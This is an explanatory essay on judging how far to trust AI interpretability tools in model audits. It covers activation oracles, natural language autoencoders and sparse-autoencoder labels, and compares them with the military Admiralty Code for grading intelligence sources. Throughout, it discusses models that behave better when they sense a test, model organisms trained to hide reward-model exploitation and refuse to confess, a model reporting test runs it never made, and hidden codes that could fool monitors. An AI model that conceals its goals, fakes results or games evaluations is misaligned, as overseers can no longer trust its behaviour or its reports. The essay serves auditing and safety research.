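# Grading trust in machine-generated explanations during model audits

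## What a model audit is and why its tools' statements need weighing

A model audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model, and for the causes of that behaviour. Developers audit their own models before release, and researchers practise on models that have been given flaws on purpose. Auditors can talk to the model they are investigating, called the target model, and can sometimes search its training data. They can now also use other AI models as tools, which take in numbers from inside the target model and produce English statements about them. Laboratories quote these statements in the safety documents they publish with new models, so it matters how far a statement can be trusted when no other evidence confirms it.

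Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes such a case. During testing, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major life decisions and repeatedly pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a grader or an evaluation. The tool that read the model's internals nevertheless returned, at several points, phrases such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model's visible reasoning did not consider that the scenario might be a roleplay or a consistency test until much later, and then only briefly.

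The auditor now has to decide how much weight to give that phrase. If it is right, the model may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested, and its good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user in the same state. If it is wrong, an auditor who believes it discounts a good result. The tool's makers treat such output as a lead. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the tool, they say that they read for themes rather than single claims and try to corroborate a finding by other methods before fully trusting it. This is sensible, but an auditor still has to decide what to believe in the meantime, or when no other method is available.

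Some behavioural evidence suggests that it matters whether a model believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and being told about a test is different from privately suspecting one. Still, in Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models, 43% of audit transcripts received a score meaning that internal readings tied test awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

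### Evidence from outside and from inside

Black-box evidence is what an auditor can learn by sending inputs to the target model and studying its outputs. Most of it comes from ordinary conversation, but the auditor can also write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation.

White-box evidence comes from the model's internals, chiefly its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Later layers compute on these numbers, and the last layer's result determines the next token. Any information the model has computed about its situation and will use later must therefore be encoded somewhere in its activations, even if it never appears in the output.

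Nobody can read the lists directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into many simple features, each with a short label. A verbalizer returns whole sentences. The two main kinds of verbalizer are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents the first kind, which takes activations and an auditor's question and answers the question. An NLA describes an activation without being given a question, and a second model must rebuild the activation from that description. The phrase about the "synthetic conversation" came from an NLA.

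Auditors have reason to look inside a model because it can learn what its examiners want to see. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* compares this to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters professed to love him. Two of them understood the test and flattered him. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* states that if models recognize that they are being evaluated and act on this without saying so, people who monitor outputs will systematically miss it.

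In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams deliberately produced a small version of the problem. They trained coding models to add type hints, optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles, more often when the context looked like a test. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The difference in type hints between test-like and ordinary contexts remained, at 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. An auditor who relied on the models' own words would miss this effect, but could still catch it with black-box evidence by comparing behaviour across contexts, provided the auditor knew which behaviour to compare.

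White-box evidence from a verbalizer has its own weakness, because an auditor who uses one to look inside the target model is reading the output of a second opaque model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who built the NLA, describe its verbalizer as fundamentally a black box in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbalizer could in principle draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes.

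### Models with known secrets

In a real audit, there is no known correct answer to check the findings against, so researchers make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic ran such a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, language models often receive scores from a reward model, another AI that imitates human judgement. The group that planted the flaw invented 52 errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, and taught the target model that reward models make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why. The finished model also exploited the other five, which the group had never rewarded and had kept as a check. The only thing linking all 52 behaviours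 was that the model had learned reward models score them highly. Even the group that planted the flaw inferred the objective from how the behaviour spread rather than observing it, and they could do so with confidence because they had controlled the training.

One game with four teams, three of which found the answer, provides little evidence about which tools work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 model organisms for *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery and secret political loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts before this training, and on about 2% after the stronger of two anti-confession methods. Asking the target model directly is therefore a poor substitute for an audit.

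### Text claims, state claims and causal claims

A single output from a verbalizer can mix claims that need different checks. In another example from Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies, in a chat where it could not run code. It wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's text for those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session" and described the model as making up a story about an experiment.

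The statement that no run took place is a text claim, which is a claim about what the input says. Anyone can confirm it by checking the transcript. Other text claims fail this check. For example, one NLA output quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the context. Such an output is a confabulation, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the activation.

A state claim is a statement about what the target model represents, such as the claim that the model represented the run as fictitious while it wrote the note. The transcript cannot confirm this claim, and a true text claim does not establish it either, because the model might have written the note without representing, at that moment, whether any run had happened.

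The claim that the model wrote the note to pass off an invented result is a causal claim, meaning a claim about what made the model act. It could be false even if the state claim is true. The model might hold an accurate record that nothing ran and still write the note out of a habit of ending coding answers with test results. Checking a causal claim requires changing the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

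Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a check on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and used the NLA's second model to turn the original and edited versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the target model's activation at a single token. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit changed only the words about reward, so it could not have worked simply by promoting a word the researchers wanted to see in the answer. But the behaviour was brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

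Auditors can easily infer a causal claim from evidence that supports only a state claim. In another test, the same team gave the model an arithmetic problem and a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the NLA's text referred to deception. These references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and not earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned a deception. An auditor in a hurry would conclude from the same text that the model had planned to deceive the user.

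### Why nobody can mark a state claim directly

A causal claim is stronger than a state claim and takes more work to check, but the experiment produces a visible result, such as whether the model writes an odd number. No such result settles a state claim. In a well-known safety test, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the NLA produced the explanation "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check this explanation against the truth, because the model's belief is unobservable. They can, however, vary how test-like the scenario looks and see whether the tool's readings rise and fall with it. A match would support the readings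 in general, but it would not show whether any single sentence is right.

Asking the model afterwards does not help much. It might answer dishonestly. It might also answer honestly, but only after connecting clues it had not connected when it acted, in which case the answer describes a belief it formed later.

The wording of the tool's output can also be ambiguous. When the same researchers built an automatic grader to count signs of test awareness, they mainly struggled to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. The phrase "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt", from the emotional-support conversation, could express a suspicion of being graded, but it could equally describe a type of text, as a reader might recognise an exam question in a newspaper without feeling examined.

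*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes the problem more precise by separating truths about the input, truths that the activation settles, and truths about the whole computation, including the model's plans or intentions. These categories roughly correspond to text, state and causal claims. Many different computations could produce the same activation, so the activation settles a claim only if the claim is true of all of them. In symbols, if A(π) is the set of claims true of a computation π, then an activation h settles the claims in the intersection of A(π′) over all π′ that produce h.

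An activation need not encode every detail of the input, so a verbalizer can make a correct claim about the input without having read it from the activation. An auditor who already has the transcript needs a verbalizer only for claims that the transcript cannot check. Denamganaï adds that any experiment that labels such claims true or false must either solve or assume away the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows but does not report.

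### The auditor and the single informant

An intelligence analyst faces much the same difficulty when she cannot enter a foreign ministry and depends on one informant who has seen part of what goes on inside. An NLA's explanation is also partial, since it is based on one activation, from one layer, at one token. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response, though some responses were thousands of tokens long. Test awareness appeared less often in the NLA's explanations than it did openly in the model's own text.

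Auditors do not know how often their tools are wrong. They can count false claims about the text a model read, but that count does not give them the error rate for claims about the model's internal state. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) points out that activation oracles return their answers without any measure of confidence. A plausible report can also be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Errors like this one fit the subject, so they are hard to notice when there is no passage to check against.

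Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to act on these reports. A developer that ignores a true report may release a model based on tests that the model recognized as tests. Believing a false report can also do harm. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some auditing tools indicated misalignment where there was none, which can lead an automated auditor to pursue false leads.

An auditor has one large advantage over an analyst questioning an informant. The auditor can routinely ask a verbalizer the same question thousands of times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and can test it on models whose secrets are already known. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp used models into which researchers had trained a secret word that never appears in the output, and collected 6,000 samples for each pairing of an oracle with a method of estimating its confidence. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations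 per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

Getting the same answer repeatedly is limited evidence, since a tool with a consistent bias will give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers can measure a tool's error rate on secret words because they planted those words themselves, but nobody planted a suspicion of being graded in the emotional-support conversation. The measured error rate applies to that possible suspicion only if the tool detects both equally well.

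## How the tools turn activations into sentences

How well a tool detects something that nobody planted depends largely on its training. Ideal training data would pair activations with true statements about a model's hidden beliefs and plans, but nobody has such data. Developers therefore train each tool on a substitute task, such as predicting nearby words, and the tool can produce false sentences wherever that task differs from reporting what an auditor wants to know.

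### Activation oracles

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model and is trained further to take activations as input. *Activation Oracles* builds on LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. Earlier models for this task were built for narrow uses, such as describing what the target model believed about its user. *Activation Oracles* uses more training data, and more kinds of it, to try to produce a model that can answer any question about activations.

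To use an oracle, an auditor runs the target model on some text and saves its activations at chosen tokens. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer they came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At the oracle's second layer, each saved activation enters through this formula:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that the oracle has computed at placeholder i, vᵢ is the saved activation from the target model, and h′ᵢ is the list that the oracle's later layers use. The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing vᵢ by its length and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ makes it as long as hᵢ. Suppose hᵢ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and vᵢ is (0, 20). The formula shrinks vᵢ to (0, 5) and adds it to hᵢ, giving (3, 9). A vᵢ of (0, 2) would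 give the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but none of the information that the target model encodes in its length.

The team adds the activation to the oracle's own state at that layer because replacing that state made activations grow 100,000-fold during training. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 instead replaces the state, one layer earlier, and reads from only one layer of the target model, while the others learn to read from three. Tools called "activation oracles" may therefore make different errors.

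The training set contains about a million examples of three types:

| Type of example | Number | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes or no about the text, for example whether it is positive or in the past tense |
| Questions about system prompts | 64,000 | An answer about the standing instructions in the target model's prompt, such as the tone they ask for |

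In every type of training example, the correct answer is about text. No example asks about a secret or an intention, and none uses activations from a fine-tuned model (one given further training, as model organisms are). An auditor who asks an oracle what a model is hiding therefore relies on the oracle's skill carrying over to a task far from its training. This sometimes works, as oracles have succeeded with planted secrets.

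Oracles are trained mostly to guess nearby words, so an oracle can answer a question by recovering the text around the activation and paraphrasing it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and adds that an oracle can also answer using its own abilities as a capable language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case of text inversion when they trained oracles on two or three million examples of recovering the preceding text. On one test, these oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text.

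The system-prompt questions may also teach an oracle to guess. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that many of these questions, which come from LatentQA, ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations probably do not contain. An oracle that must answer anyway learns to produce something plausible. They replaced these questions with ones written by another AI, which split the target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This helped more than any other change in their recipe, which also used more layers and doubled the strength of the injected activation. However, the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

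The auditor's question can prompt a false answer. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model had responded to a query about bypassing electronic locks. When asked to explain the response, their oracle invented a rationale about choosing the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA, which receives no question that could shape a made-up explanation.

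### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation. The activation, rescaled to a standard length, replaces one token in that prompt. The verbalizer returns four or five snippets of text, which differ each time even for the same activation because it samples its words at random from the probabilities it computes. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that the activation came from, and it has to rebuild the activation from these snippets alone.

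Training minimises the reconstruction loss L = E‖h − AR(z)‖². Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, AR(z) is the reconstructor's list of numbers, and E stands for the average over many activations and texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues express the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The symbol h̄ stands for the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the mean. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have mean (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.50 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.1, 0.9) for the second, the squared errors are 0.18 and 0.02. They average 0.10, so the FVE is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80, the top of the range that the NLAs for Claude models reached. Because the FVE is computed from the average error,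 and the first error here is nine times the second, a published FVE gives an auditor little information about the particular activation being examined.

The verbalizer produces nonsense at first because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off snippets of text at random points, saved the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what came next. One snippet about Korean court politics broke off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote in its summary that the name of the dynasty needed completing. The team then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

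Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses, based on the text, about what another model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, since a document contains no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude might imagine. They did not study the effect carefully.

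Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE further. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Each update makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that gave smaller reconstruction errors, and trains the reconstructor on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the warm start, but neither the penalty nor the reconstruction error measures whether a description is true.

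The choice of layer affects what information an NLA can recover. In the auditing game with the model that exploited reward-model errors, explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the general idea of reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. If an NLA's explanations don't mention a subject, the information may simply be at another layer.

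Auditors also often receive a fine-tuned copy of the model the NLA was trained on, and training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested unchanged verbalizers on twelve such copies, each fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of tokens, so a verbalizer can work on a copy it wasn't trained on. The misses are harder to interpret because the activation may not contain the secret at every token.

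### Tests for hidden codes

Because the reward depends only on reconstruction, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which the text carries information that a human reader cannot see. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their finished NLAs for such a code by rewriting explanations and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and that drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but these rewrites also discard information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

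Denamganaï ran a similar test on a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction towards that of an unrelated text. Paraphrases by another AI moved it a median of 2.1% of the way. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2%, which is weak evidence of a code because ordinary English also depends on word order. More worryingly, about one paraphrase in twenty moved it over 25%, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones would.

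In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and market scenes. Dingeto built these texts from templates, so every fact in them was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer gave false values for some details and the reconstructor came to rely on them. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet read. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, reliance on the false details mostly disappeared, while reliance on true ones remained.

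Rewriting tests would probably miss a code made of false claims, because a good paraphrase or French translation preserves every claim, including the false ones. The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and by Denamganaï are good evidence against codes in the exact wording, but they don't rule out codes in the content. Dingeto's toy models do not show that full-sized NLAs have such codes.

### Where invented details may come from

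Dingeto tested a public NLA for a Qwen model and found that its explanations allowed good reconstructions, mainly because they captured the general subject of the text. When Dingeto changed single specific claims to false alternatives, the reconstruction got measurably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Separate measurements agreed with the result, and Dingeto concludes that most of the details with no measurable effect are not in the activation at all.

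The verbalizer writes specific details anyway, and the warm start may be one reason. Claude had the text in front of it, and the prompt told it to be specific and invited it to include examples from the text. The verbalizer had to learn to imitate Claude's answers from an activation that might contain only the subject. It could at best supply a detail that fitted the subject, which would explain errors such as the Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Bauer and colleagues criticize LatentQA for the same flaw, that whoever wrote the training answers had information the tool lacks.

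*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines what happens if Claude's guesses in the warm start are confabulated. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible, and training for reconstruction barely corrected this bad start. Denamganaï reports that this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, while an AI judge rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%.

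It is less clear whether reinforcement learning makes matters worse. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. The two teams used different models, and one judged plausibility while the other judged agreement with the text. Neither found that more training made a normal NLA more truthful in its details.

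### Identifying an activation without describing it

Zhang and Turner's two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one produces far less believable text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a reason for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes it from other activations, but the text can be wrong about what the activation does.

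They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first links an internal state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the second part could be deleted, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score, as long as the new words do not shift the reconstruction. They compare the explanation to a witness's description that lets the police pick out a suspect but does not establish what the suspect did that night.

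Šekrst and Geld contrast the reconstruction score with a test by intervention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented the state in question, the swap would probably have failed. A reconstruction score does not test for false descriptions in this way.

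Denamganaï's main experiment supports the argument. Denamganaï took explanations from the public Qwen NLA, had another AI write versions that changed one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and measured which text gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat the altered versions only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), where chance is 50%. On average, the false edits increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

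This experiment could exaggerate the result because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, and NLAs often invent details. Where the original claim was false, the reconstructor would not be expected to favour it, which would pull the result towards 50%. The perfect score against other activations does not depend on this assumption. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool, found the same combination. Denamganaï reports that the tool's descriptions matched the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* Chalnev says that they are very lossy and that what they say about the surrounding context is usually a guess.

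Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, have two results that would be unlikely if the reconstruction score had nothing to do with truth. First, they gave NLAs for three Claude models five tests with known answers, and test scores rose as the FVE rose, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Second, deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

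Šekrst and Geld reply that the deletion test covered only claims about the input text, the kind that identify an activation. They also point out that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. This is expected if the score measures closeness to the subject, since true claims are on average the closest. The five tests have a similar limit, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of them. The results show that explanations contain more usable information as training proceeds, but individual sentences could still be wrong about the model's reasons.

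The auditing game is harder for Šekrst and Geld to explain. As training went on, the NLA's explanations generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, even on prompts that gave no hint of it, so they did more than summarise the input. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the planted documents. The activation may have triggered this knowledge in the verbalizer without containing all of it.

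The evidence supports Šekrst and Geld most clearly on causal claims. Training can give some reward for a true claim about the model's state. If a model represents a suspicion that it is being tested, this should alter the activation, and text that mentions the suspicion may help the reconstructor reproduce the alteration. The reward may be tiny, because one suspicion may account for little of the activation. What the suspicion later makes the model do depends on the rest of the computation, and training does not reward a claim about that effect for being true.

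Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to check a clause. The auditor changes the clause and sees whether the reconstruction moves. If the reconstruction does not move, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, the auditor can then test the clause against the target model's behaviour, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed "reward" to "penalty". Denamganaï's measurements suggest that the first step will often be inconclusive. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation.

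### Labels on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The SAE produces no words, so a person or, more often, an AI later looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for what those texts have in common. The gap between reconstruction and description appears at this labelling stage.

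The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld note that this test cannot distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. Suppose a feature is most active on apologies in customer-service emails. The labels "apology" and "customer service" will predict equally well until the auditor tests an apology from another context, such as a love letter.

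Many auditors take their labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) found that these labels vary substantially in reliability, and used an AI judge to filter them before training a new labelling tool. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead treats a sample of the labels as correct answers in the first stage of training, so their errors can pass into the new tool. The second stage offers some protection by rewarding a candidate label according to how strongly its associated texts activate the feature. But the reward uses the highest activation among those texts, so a label that is too narrow could still score well.

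SAE labels are easier to check than a verbalizer's sentences. A fixed calculation determines which features are active and how strongly, and the auditor can check each label against its feature's example texts. But the labels cover only the concepts the SAE has features for. In the auditing game, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so its labels could describe one of the symptoms but not their common cause.

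### The investigator agent

Auditors increasingly give these tools to an investigator agent, an AI that questions the target model, runs the tools and writes a report. In *Activation Oracles*, an agent built on GPT-5 received ten answers from an oracle and could talk to versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. It then had to state what the fine-tuning had taught. The oracle had been given the difference between the two versions' activations and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Because the question was about a text and the input was a difference between activations, the agent had to translate the answers into a claim about training.

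The agent's report is second-hand evidence. It depends on which tokens the agent examined and which phrases it chose to repeat, and the agent can misread a correct explanation or state a vague one too firmly. The choice of tokens matters because explaining every token takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

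Automatic graders add another step. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness, they counted a transcript as aware if their grader flagged any one of 50 explanations, a rule they describe as arbitrary. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently, this rule would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts. Their grader evidently did much better, since it flagged only two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. But a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much of it comes from the target model and how much from the rule.

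In a typical successful run of the auditing game, the agent got the model to do something strange, such as put chocolate in a recipe, and then read NLA explanations across the model's response until it found phrases like "known reward model biases". It quoted these phrases in its report as evidence of the root cause. The auditor cannot tell whether such a phrase appeared at one token or at forty unless the agent also keeps the explanations it read but did not quote.

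## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

When an investigator agent quotes a verbalizer in its report, the reader usually has not seen the explanations that the quoted phrases came from. Intelligence services also work with second-hand statements, because the officer who collects a report is often not the analyst who uses it. Many services therefore give each report a two-character grade, such as B2, in which the letter grades the source and the number grades the information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this system, called the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, traces it to 1939, when the Director of Naval Intelligence needed to evaluate a large number of reports from ships, agents and allied services without adding long written caveats. The encyclopedia article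 *Intelligence source and information reliability* credits John Godfrey, the director at the time.

### The two scales

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* uses these labels for the two scales:

| Number | Credibility of the information | Letter | Reliability of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | A | Completely reliable |
| 2 | Probably true | B | Usually reliable |
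| 3 | Possibly true | C | Fairly reliable |
| 4 | Doubtful | D | Not usually reliable |
| 5 | Improbable | E | Unreliable |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | F | Reliability cannot be judged |

NATO tells evaluators to grade the source and the report independently, so that a good opinion of one does not improve the grade of the other. If the source is a sensor, evaluators also draw on what is known about its accuracy. They should also consider whether the source had access to the information.

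An evaluator grades a source F when there is no basis for judging it, usually because the source is new, and grades information 6 when there is nothing to compare it with. Neither grade is the lowest on its scale. A source graded F may turn out to be excellent, so an analyst who treats F as worse than E ranks a new source below one with a history of false reports.

A rating of 1 now means "completely credible", but *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older NATO standard in which it meant "confirmed by other sources". The older label describes a check that somebody carried out, while the newer one describes how strongly the evaluator believes the report. The older label also had a problem. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) pointed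 out that a few sources might confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable item.

Suppose a driver at a foreign ministry has reported 40 times on the minister's visitors, and 30 of these reports proved right. He now reports that the minister will recall an ambassador next week. The analyst gives him a B for his record. She then grades the report's content, regardless of who sent it, by comparing it with what else she knows. The two governments have quarrelled in public, which supports the report, but the ambassador has just renewed the lease on his house, which counts against it. She chooses a 3, so the full grade is B3. If she had known nothing else relevant to the recall, the grade would have been B6.

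The driver's B is too generous for this report. He earned it by reporting what he could see from his car, but the new report is about what the minister intends to do. Unless the driver overheard a conversation, he is guessing. NATO's instruction to consider a source's access should lead the analyst to notice this, but the two-character grade has no place to record it.

A British law-enforcement variant, described in *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, a page from the tax authority HMRC, gives a 2 to information the source knows personally and a 3 to information the source doesn't know personally but that is corroborated. It grades an untested source E, whereas NATO uses F. A reader who confused the two systems could mistake an untested source for an unreliable one.

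### How well people use the code

In practice, the two grades tend to match. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968, and Samet summarises their results. Fewer than half of the reports were graded at all. Of the grades given, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74%. Some matching is expected, since a source whose reports usually prove true will probably be right again. But when three in four graded reports have the same grade, the grade does little to help an analyst choose between them. Evaluators may also choose B2 because it is favourable without committing them to certainty.

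Samet tested whether 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course thought of a report's two grades as related. Samet told them one grade and asked how probable each value of the other was. Ten gave every value the same chance, one in six. The other 27, on average, thought the matching grade most likely. Samet concludes that neither logic nor evidence supports the assumption that the grades are independent.

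This is a good objection to treating the grades as statistically unrelated, but NATO's rule can also be read as an instruction to judge each one separately. Two doctors who examine the same patient separately will often agree, and their agreement is stronger evidence because neither heard the other's opinion first. But the rule seems hard to follow. Of the 37 captains, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

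The number appears harder to assign than the letter. In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer on about 15% of letters and 49% of numbers. A flow diagram that led them to a grade through simple questions did not improve their results.

Readers of the grades also disagree about what they mean. When Samet asked the captains how likely a report from a "fairly reliable" source was to be true, their answers ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. They agreed much more closely on how the grades rank. Samet had them assign a probability to each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, and the average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A reader can therefore use the code to tell which of two reports the evaluator trusts more, but not to judge accurately how much more.

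Even a single reader may not use the code consistently. Samet asked the captains to imagine that the enemy would attack one of two camps and that they had a report naming each camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, and the captains chose which was more likely to be true. Samet then compared these choices with the probabilities the same captains had given. Kelly and colleagues report that in about a third of cases, a captain had rated the chosen report no more probable than the rejected one. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

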